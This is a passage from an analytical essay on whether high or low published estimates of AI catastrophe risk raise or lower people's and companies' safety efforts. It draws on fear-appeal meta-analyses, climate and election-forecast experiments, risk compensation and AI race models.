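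The comment describes one unnamed researcher's experience second-hand and doesn't mention whether they did less work. It does suggest that the researcher was discouraged by a claim about efficacy, that researchers' own plans would fail, rather than by the probability of doom.

The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that prophecies of doom leave most people feeling powerless: "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." François Chollet, then at Google, described hearing from people so sure they would die within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped all long-term planning.

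Some messages on the online chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, describe distress. One member described months of grief, another six months of panic about saving their family, and another trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. The distress seems real, and it is a harm caused by alarming forecasts even if nobody stops working. But a critic of the movement selected the messages, so they can't show how common such feelings are, and even he conceded that not everyone in the group was affected in the same way. The messages also don't show people giving up, since the writers had joined a campaign's chat server.

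LeCun objected that a small number of radicals, funded by rich and terrified donors, had gained major influence over policymakers. If he is right, fear of AI made some people politically active, which complicates the charge that high stated risk lowers effort. An example from Chollet complicates it too. He had heard from people who don't save for retirement because they expect AI to bring abundance, so someone can stop planning for old age without believing in doom.

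None of this evidence shows whether people with a high p(doom) are more likely to leave the field. The survey of 80 people recorded thoughts of cutting back or leaving, not departures, and because it covered people still at work, it missed those who had already left. No published study appears to have recorded people's estimates and then followed them to see who left. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field, but that figure doesn't explain why the others left. Some may have lost hope, and others may not have found a job. MATS tracked 18 researchers after their extended fellowships ended and found that about 17% were unemployed five months later, which it attributed partly to a shortage of positions.

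## How high stated risk can raise effort

Worry about AI also brings people into the field and keeps some of them working long hours. Since the 1950s, health researchers have studied when frightening information leads people to act. Most of their experiments test fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to do something about it, such as quitting smoking or getting vaccinated.

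### Threat and efficacy

One of the most widely used theories is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat's severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). In a breast cancer message, for example, "many women die of this disease" stresses severity, and "you could be one of them" stresses susceptibility. People who think the threat is small ignore the message.

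People who take the threat seriously then judge efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is whether the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is whether the person can carry it out. A campaign against HIV might address response efficacy by telling people that condoms greatly reduce the risk of infection, and self-efficacy by telling them that condoms are easy to use.

People who think they can do something useful try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. People who don't think so try to control their fear, since that is all they feel able to change. They may avoid the subject or deny the danger. They may also turn against the message, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about excessive drinking, calls reactance. The model predicts that a more frightening message will produce more action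 when efficacy is high and more avoidance when it is low.

The fatalists Kerwin found in Malawi still believed in the danger, whereas someone who controls their fear may stop believing in it. A fatalist and a person in denial may both do nothing about AI, but in a survey the fatalist would report a high p(doom) and the person in denial a low one.

Fear control is hard to identify from the outside. The readers who dismissed Hubinger's 10% as fear marketing may have been controlling their fear, or they may have distrusted Anthropic without being frightened.

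### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The meta-analysis averaged the outcomes for attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample.

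The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. The typical person who saw a fear appeal ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The table shows the results most relevant to AI.

| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
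| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Topic is environmental or social | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

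Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they told people what they could do, or that doing it would work. Messages without such a statement still had a positive effect on average, contrary to the prediction that they would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals did more harm than good on average.

Messages that were more than moderately frightening seemed to work no better than moderately frightening ones, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. If the same is true of AI, people who already find a 20% chance of catastrophe alarming may not do any more if they are told the chance is 90%.

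The efficacy result is uncertain, partly because the studies that included an efficacy statement were not chosen at random and may have differed in other ways. Experiments that directly varied the statement also gave mixed results. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect on intentions without an efficacy statement and an effect of 0.81 with one. In a smaller study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the frightening message worked best without an efficacy statement, and adding only reassurance that people could manage the exercise eliminated the effect.

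Behaviour is also harder to change than one would expect from the average score. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42). When messages also stressed that the danger applied to the reader, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63. A vivid description of extinction by AI conveys only severity, while a probability with a deadline also tells readers how likely they are to be affected.

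Peters, Ruiter and Kok were stricter about evidence in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and stressing efficacy worked only when the threat was high (0.71). Six studies are not many, but they are the most relevant to what makes people act, and they suggest that fear without efficacy may change what people think without changing what they do.

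Newer research on vaccination hasn't filled this gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Individual messages can also backfire. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

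Organisations as well as researchers disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Like the Malawi study, most of these experiments concern dangers that people can reduce for themselves. The environmental and social topics in the table are probably the nearest comparison to AI catastrophe. Their average effect is close to the overall average, but it comes from only 13 samples, so the true effect could be close to zero.

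### Sharing a post and planting a tree

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because addressing it also requires many people to act together and each person's contribution is tiny. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One deliberately gloomy message told participants that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

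Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a post about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and they could stop whenever they liked.

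The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other message did. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. Trying to win over AI sceptics by frightening them might backfire in the same way.

The difference may be due to how much effort each action takes and whether other people see it. Sharing a post takes seconds and lets worried people express their concern in public, so they may do it even if they doubt it will help. Searching pages of numbers is tedious and nobody sees it, so people have little reason to continue unless they believe the trees matter. A message can make people more worried while making a single tree seem more futile, which would increase sharing but reduce planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues similarly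 suggest that the message may have left people feeling helpless.

The extended parallel process model only partly fits this result. All participants heard that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight climate change, and all had passed a practice round, so they had reason to believe both that the action works and that they could do it, which are the model's two kinds of efficacy. If helplessness was the cause, a description of overwhelming disaster may stop people from believing an efficacy statement that would otherwise convince them.

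The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have planted fewer trees simply because they had less time left for the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five other messages appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy one did not. The task also came after all the other questions. In the control group, 53% of participants planted all eight trees, so greater motivation could not have led them to plant more.

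Sharing a post might also make people feel that they have done their part, and so less willing to plant trees. Within every group, the people willing to share also planted more trees, but that doesn't rule out a small effect of this kind, because committed people tend to do more of both.

In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect American participants. The scientists did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to distrust confident claims, from either side, about how alarming AI forecasts affect motivation.

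### Messages about AI

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. If they are right, alarm about extinction may only move effort from one problem to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this by showing individuals stories about existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the stories increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, but notes that this doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Regulators have limited staff, so they may have to choose between the two problems even when people worry about both.

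*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at public debate and policy and found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms. Attention to those harms had held steady or grown while discussion of extinction increased. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. AI was becoming more important throughout, so interest in every kind of AI harm might have grown anyway, and interest in immediate harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

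In the survey at the Harvard event in March 2026, attendees estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before the talk and again after the audience discussion. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the discussion opened to the audience. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

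The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the change. Attendees chose from bands, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones, so almost any rise in the median would have been at least 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of those who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

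In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to report a higher figure, even anonymously. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Without a control group, the study also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening thinking about the subject and answering the same questions twice.

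Nobody recorded what the audience did afterwards, which is the main limitation of this survey as evidence about effort. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so it is more like sharing a post than planting trees. Attendees also didn't say whether they thought anything could reduce the risk, so we can't tell from the survey whether they left feeling motivated or helpless.

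People may need to believe in a remedy as well as a threat before they support action. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced systems, and so were people who trusted the government more. People who trust the government presumably have more faith that its rules would work, so the second result fits this idea. But this was a single survey, and people who already favour regulation may describe AI as dangerous partly to justify their view.

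### Forecasts that give people something to do

A bare p(doom) tells people about a threat but not about efficacy. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 25% chance that governments will agree a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% with the treaty and 60% without it. Their overall p(doom) is

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%.

Another forecaster may say 50% while thinking that a treaty would make no difference. Readers who see only "50%" can't tell which view the forecaster holds, and those who already feel powerless may assume that nothing would help.

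Publishing both conditional probabilities, 20% and 60%, would convey response efficacy, the belief that acting can reduce the risk. Publishing only one would not be enough. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that people can survive by not building the system, but someone who believes a company somewhere is bound to build it will conclude only that everyone dies.

News reports can also drop a forecast's conditions. The Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A headline saying that the audience saw a 70% chance of catastrophe would leave out this assumption, which suggests a remedy: impeding the companies.

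Readers can have good conditional probabilities and still not know what they themselves can do. A treaty might work, but an ordinary reader can't sign one. For self-efficacy, readers need a specific action within their reach, such as writing to a particular legislator before a vote, and some reason to think the legislator counts the letters. The fear-appeal results suggest that people will agree to write one letter more readily than to make a lasting commitment, although changing careers may do far more good. Readers also need to believe that the action would help, and a forecaster who thinks no available action would help can't honestly say that one would.

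More precise information about the problem won't necessarily lead people to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), another large comparison of climate messages, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, even though major environmental organisations promote the method. Knowing how much they add to the problem doesn't by itself show people that a change they could make would matter.

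To test this directly for AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read the 50% forecast alone, the same forecast split into 20% and 60%, or the split forecast with a request to contact a legislator. All three groups would need the same opportunity to contact a legislator, and the messages should take equally long to read, to avoid the problem in the climate study. If the number of letters and calls over the following month differed little between the groups, efficacy would matter less for AI than the health research suggests.

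## How reassurance can lower precaution

People may become less careful after hearing good news about a risk. If the news is a real gain in safety, such as better brakes, the gain can make up for some of the carelessness. But a forecaster may lower their p(doom) although nobody has made AI any safer, and the lower estimate can't make up for any carelessness it causes.

### Seat belts and careless driving

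A simple formula gives the harm that an activity does:

total harm = amount of activity × risk per unit of activity.

Suppose that safer cars halve the risk of death per mile. If people drive as much as before, the cars prevent 50 of every 100 deaths. If people drive 30% more miles, 65 deaths remain (1.3 × 50), so the extra driving offsets 15 of the 50 deaths the cars could have prevented, or 30%. If people drive twice as far, as many die as before, and if they drive even further, more die.

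The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers wearing seat belts feel safer and drive less carefully, which causes more accidents and endangers other people. He thought drivers had cancelled most of the benefit of the car safety improvements of his time. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which drivers adjust their driving to maintain a fixed target level of risk and so should always cancel the entire benefit.

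*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tested Peltzman's idea with data from all 50 American states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997, when almost every state introduced a seat belt law. If belts make drivers careless, more cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists should die as more drivers wear them, because a driver's belt doesn't protect people outside the car. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths, while deaths among people in cars fell.

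Earlier studies had mixed results. Some found more deaths where more drivers wore seat belts, but people may wear belts because the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav reduced this problem by looking at changes in belt use caused by new seat-belt laws, and the apparent evidence that belts made drivers careless disappeared.

They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the federal government's figure of 5,536. Careless driving might explain part of that gap, but it should also have killed more people outside cars, though a small effect could have escaped notice. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, by Anderson and colleagues in 2023. In their updated data, laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing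 a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

National death totals can mislead as a test of the full offset that Wilde predicted. American road deaths showed no clear trend over the period Cohen and Einav studied, even though deaths per mile fell, because total driving increased. The population was growing, and people had many reasons to drive more that had nothing to do with feeling safe.

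People offset varying shares of a safety gain by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring competition between AI developers, states that people usually give up some, but not all, of a safety device's benefit. The economics essay *Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of a large offset in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, and suggests that the offset depends on how much people can gain by taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win, whereas a reckless airline pilot would save the passengers only a few minutes.

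When reassurance lowers people's estimate of a risk but not the risk itself, there is no gain in safety to make up for reduced precaution. Kerwin's information roughly halved Malawian villagers' estimates of the risk of HIV, and their sexual activity rose by only 11% on average. But the virus was as infectious as before, so the extra activity could only add to infections, unless the people who became more careful were also the most likely to catch or spread it.

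### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether hearing about such progress would motivate people to do more about climate change. In their first survey, of 574 people, those with stronger negative emotions about the climate tended to be more motivated to reduce emissions and more confident that they could make a difference. Hope had a much weaker connection with both.

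In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one, and the message did less to increase their motivation. Hornsey and Fielding thought good news might make people feel more capable of solving the problem, and so offset any complacency, but they found no sign of this.

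Hornsey and Fielding compared the optimistic message with a pessimistic one, so the difference may be partly because the pessimistic message raised motivation, not only because the optimistic one lowered it. They also measured motivation rather than action, and the tree-planting experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues suggests that the two can move in opposite directions.

The reason for hope also seems to matter. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated "constructive" hope, such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from false hope, such as the belief that nature will take care of global warming. People with constructive hope were more willing to support climate policies or take political action, as were people with constructive doubts, who worried that most others wouldn't act. People with false hope were less willing, as were those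 with the fatalistic belief that humans can't affect the climate.

A survey can't show that the hope caused the willingness. If the hope did cause it, two equally low estimates of AI risk could have opposite effects. Someone who expects AI to turn out safe because engineers are working hard on it has a reason to support those engineers, while someone who expects intelligent machines to be kind by nature does not.

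### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts are closer to a p(doom) because they give the public a probability. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied whether such forecasts make people think an election is already decided, and whether those people are then less likely to vote.

In one study, 4,151 Americans saw a forecast for an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. The two numbers can look very different for the same race. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

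People who saw a candidate's chance of winning were about 7% more certain who would win. Those told the chance was 87% expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, compared with 56.5% among those who saw the forecast vote share. Some had confused the two measures. Among people who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of that probability.

Almost everyone (93%) said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Because this is easy to say, Westwood and colleagues made voting cost money in a second study. They gave each of 1,171 people $15 and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly improved their team's chances. They then won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning.

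Players voted less as the probability moved away from 50%. A 20-point move reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point move reduced it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

Players kept their dollar whether their team would probably win or lose, so the experiment is evidence of fatalism as much as of complacency. They don't seem to have calculated the chance of casting the deciding vote, because in a follow-up the size of the group made no difference. They apparently had a rough sense that spending a dollar was worthwhile only if the contest was close.

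The polling analyst Nate Silver said the study should not have been published, objecting that people who see probabilities are underconfident. His objection has some merit, because participants who saw the 87% forecast put the candidate's chance of winning at only 70% on average. But they also expected a landslide, and a voter who expects a landslide may stay at home whatever probability they would give if asked.

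Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make a lead look bigger but doubted that they reduce turnout. In his four studies that asked about voting, with 854 people in total, the forecast's format had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). One of Westwood's co-authors replied that asking about intentions can't reveal an effect when nearly everyone says they will vote. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, agreed with Westwood's study about perceptions. He distrusted claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but thought Urminsky's result was too imprecise to settle the question, and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

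Some evidence comes from real elections. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of mainland exit polls. Exit polls are far more informative about the result than forecasts, so 12 points is probably near the upper limit of a forecast's effect. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race.

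Confidence can affect powerful people too. Westwood and colleagues mention reports that the Obama administration responded weakly to Russian interference in the 2016 election partly because it expected Hillary Clinton to win. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said his certainty that she would win influenced his decision to tell Congress he was reopening an investigation into her emails. In both cases, the decisions of a few officials may have affected the election more than thousands of voters staying home.

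The findings apply better to people who hear a p(doom) of 1% or less and round it down to "safe" than to people who hear 10%. A 10% p(doom) implies a 90% chance of survival, which are the odds of a strong favourite in an election, but the stakes are different. A player in the game who stayed out and lost was $2 poorer, while extinction would kill everyone. Many people who would ignore a 10% chance of losing an election would be alarmed by a 10% chance of dying.

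### When developers spend safety on performance

AI developers can respond to a safety advance as Peltzman's drivers did. If a new method makes their systems more reliable, developers can keep the extra safety or release a more powerful system that is as dangerous as the old one. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By making models more reliable, the method may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

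The essay uses a simple model with one lab. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done, and C the capability of the AI that the lab chooses to build. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at 0, life without AI at k, and a safe AI at C + k. It therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

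The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. The probability of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, meaning that the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, this probability falls as S rises. The table uses k = 1 and shows what happens if the lab ignores the safety work, responds to it freely, or responds but cannot build anything above C = 3.

| Safety work | Survival if capability stays at 1 | Survival if the lab responds freely | Survival if capability cannot exceed 3 |
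|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 97% | 38% | 90% |

In the third column, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With little safety work, the lab builds nothing, so nobody dies. With more, building AI becomes worth the risk, and the lab uses every further gain in safety to make its AI more capable. The essay compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

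The last column is more realistic, because companies can't build arbitrarily powerful systems. Once the lab reaches the limit of what it can build, more safety work can only reduce the danger. So the probability of survival first falls and then rises, as it did for air travel once planes were good enough for ordinary passengers and engineers kept making flights safer.

The same model shows how much damage mistaken reassurance can do. If the lab has 2 units of safety work but believes it has 4, it will build a system with a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival will fall from 61% to 22%. A reader of the essay concluded that when people overrate a safety project, it may be worth telling them how little it has achieved.

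Competition gives companies another reason to use safety gains to increase performance. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe analysed this in a working paper of August 2022, using their safety-performance tradeoff model. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can achieve. A breakthrough in alignment makes systems safer at any given level of performance. A company could keep building the same system and benefit from the added safety, but its rivals may use the breakthrough to build something more powerful, and it risks losing to them if it doesn't do the same. Modeling Cooperation explains that this can cancel the whole gain in safety.

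If a company already builds the most powerful systems it can, it has no performance left to gain, so a safety advance makes its systems safer. Small safety advances are therefore most useful to reckless companies. Companies that hold back out of caution may respond to a small advance by holding back less, and only a large advance is sure to reduce the danger.

In this model, a safety advance raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and performance determines the winner according to one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely. Harm arises more easily in the single-lab model because capability and its benefits can grow without limit. The two models give a good reason to expect labs to use some of the benefit of safety research to increase performance, but only a weak reason to think that the research does more harm than good.

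Some safety advances also avoid the tradeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in written steps before answering, which improves their performance and lets people check their reasoning. A company would adopt such a method even if it didn't care about safety.

This applies to AI only if companies are holding back. One reader of the essay saw little restraint in the industry and concluded that safety work was simply beneficial for now. The essayist largely agreed, but expected this to change if developers became able to build systems that promised enormous benefits at a large risk.

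A company may also take risks without feeling reassured. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind their opponent, and that they also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. A company that drops a safety test after a reassuring forecast may have done so because a competitor had just released a better model.

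Low risk estimates and competition can reinforce each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the danger of a disaster. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If companies act on what they believe, a forecast that understates the danger could keep a race going that an accurate forecast would have stopped.

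### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, describes how the release disappointed many people. The model had technical bugs, and OpenAI angered users by withdrawing its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed. GPT-5 still achieved the best scores yet on several tests. Much of the disappointment therefore reflected the gap between the product and its advertising, and that gap isn't a good measure of how fast AI is improving.

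People who wanted less regulation took the release as reassurance about the danger. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said events had effectively disproved the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most of the work people do, was imminent.

These statements show officials using reassurance in an argument, but not that it changed their minds. Both men already doubted the case for strict rules before GPT-5 was released. Politicians in general did not lose interest in regulation. California passed SB 53, the first major American law on AI safety, within two months of the release, although legislators had started work on it well before GPT-5 came out.

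The worried researchers also felt some relief. Most of those interviewed said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year earlier, and Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." But the 20 people interviewed remained committed to their work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that even AGI 30 years away would justify many people working on the problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent.

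The interviews document relief, along with a fear that policymakers would become complacent. They don't record a company dropping a safety test or a funder cancelling a grant because GPT-5 had disappointed. But they can't show that nobody relaxed, because they covered prominent people whose careers and reputations depend on the danger being serious, and would have missed a donor who quietly lost interest.

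A later AGI date is useful mainly if people spend the extra years preparing. If funders respond by giving misalignment a lower priority, the delay may achieve very little. Forecasts can also move earlier again. Toner pointed out that researchers used to expect AGI in many decades, whereas most now expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20 years, so the slightly later forecasts in 2025 reversed only a small part of the earlier shift towards sooner dates.

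Low figures from superforecasters can reassure people in a similar way. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. They also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A few weeks later, some people concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled.

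One surprise like this doesn't show that the extinction forecast was wrong. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But among the experts on the Institute's panel, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Someone reassured by a low estimate that assumed slow progress should be less reassured once progress turns out to be fast.

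### When it is right to relax

Optimists can reply that relaxing is the correct response to a low risk. Someone who accurately judges a danger to be tiny and spends the money on something else isn't complacent. Unnecessary precautions can also cause deaths, for example by delaying a useful medicine.

Suppose a safety rule would delay medical AI by a year, causing 100,000 deaths, but would also remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people alive. On average, the rule would prevent more deaths than it causes if the risk of extinction is above about 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. If LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, the rule would do more harm than good. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would prevent about three million deaths on average, 30 times as many as it would cause.

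The optimists' argument is sound, but a risk that is low by everyday standards can still justify expensive precautions. The numbers here are invented. A rule that did less to prevent extinction would be justified only if the risk were higher. If governments could agree on the risk, they could use the same calculation to decide which rules to drop.

An accurate low estimate can stop being accurate when people act on it. Suppose that a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with strict safety rules and 20% without them, and is 90% sure that governments will adopt the rules. The overall estimate is

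0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If officials see only the 3.8%, decide that the danger is small and abandon the rules, the risk becomes 20%. In the discussion of Gelman's article, one reader proposed that forecasters allow for the effect of publishing their forecasts. Here that may be impossible with a single number. If officials would drop the rules after reading 3.8% and keep them after reading 20%, publishing either figure would make it wrong. Publishing both conditional probabilities, 2% with the rules and 20% without them, avoids the problem because both remain correct whatever officials decide.

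## How long odds can favour risky plans

People may drop precautions when they feel reassured, but also when they expect catastrophe if things continue as they are. A plan that could make things much worse seems to add little risk if the worst is going to happen anyway.

Economists call one version of this gambling for resurrection. The managers of a nearly bankrupt bank may make very risky loans. If the loans pay off, the bank survives, and if they don't, it fails anyway, with larger losses for its creditors. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war. Suppose that a president will lose office after even a limited defeat, and that fighting on offers a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of a much heavier defeat. The president may fight on because he would lose office after either defeat, though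 soldiers and civilians would suffer more from the heavier one.

An AI company close to collapse would have a similar reason to release a model it hadn't tested. A researcher who fears extinction is in a different position, because extinction would kill the researcher too. The researcher risks other people's lives, believing that those people have nothing left to lose, which is true only if the forecast is right.

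People also take bad gambles simply because they dislike losing. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. With losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average. The pattern reversed when the probabilities were small. Most participants preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, much as people do when they buy insurance. Someone who hears that AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance may therefore want to pay for safety, while someone who hears 90% may want to gamble.

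The wording of a forecast could also matter. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. By analogy, "a 70% chance of doom" might make people more willing to gamble than "a 30% chance of survival". But the choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of how people would make real decisions about careers or laws.

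### When a wider spread helps

Sometimes the gamble really is the better choice. Suppose again that humanity survives only if the quality of its safety work passes a threshold T, and that luck follows a bell curve. A plan whose results have mean μ and standard deviation σ then succeeds with probability

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a result below z. Plan A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plan B is worse on average, with a mean of −0.5, but its standard deviation is 2.

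| Threshold | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.0% |

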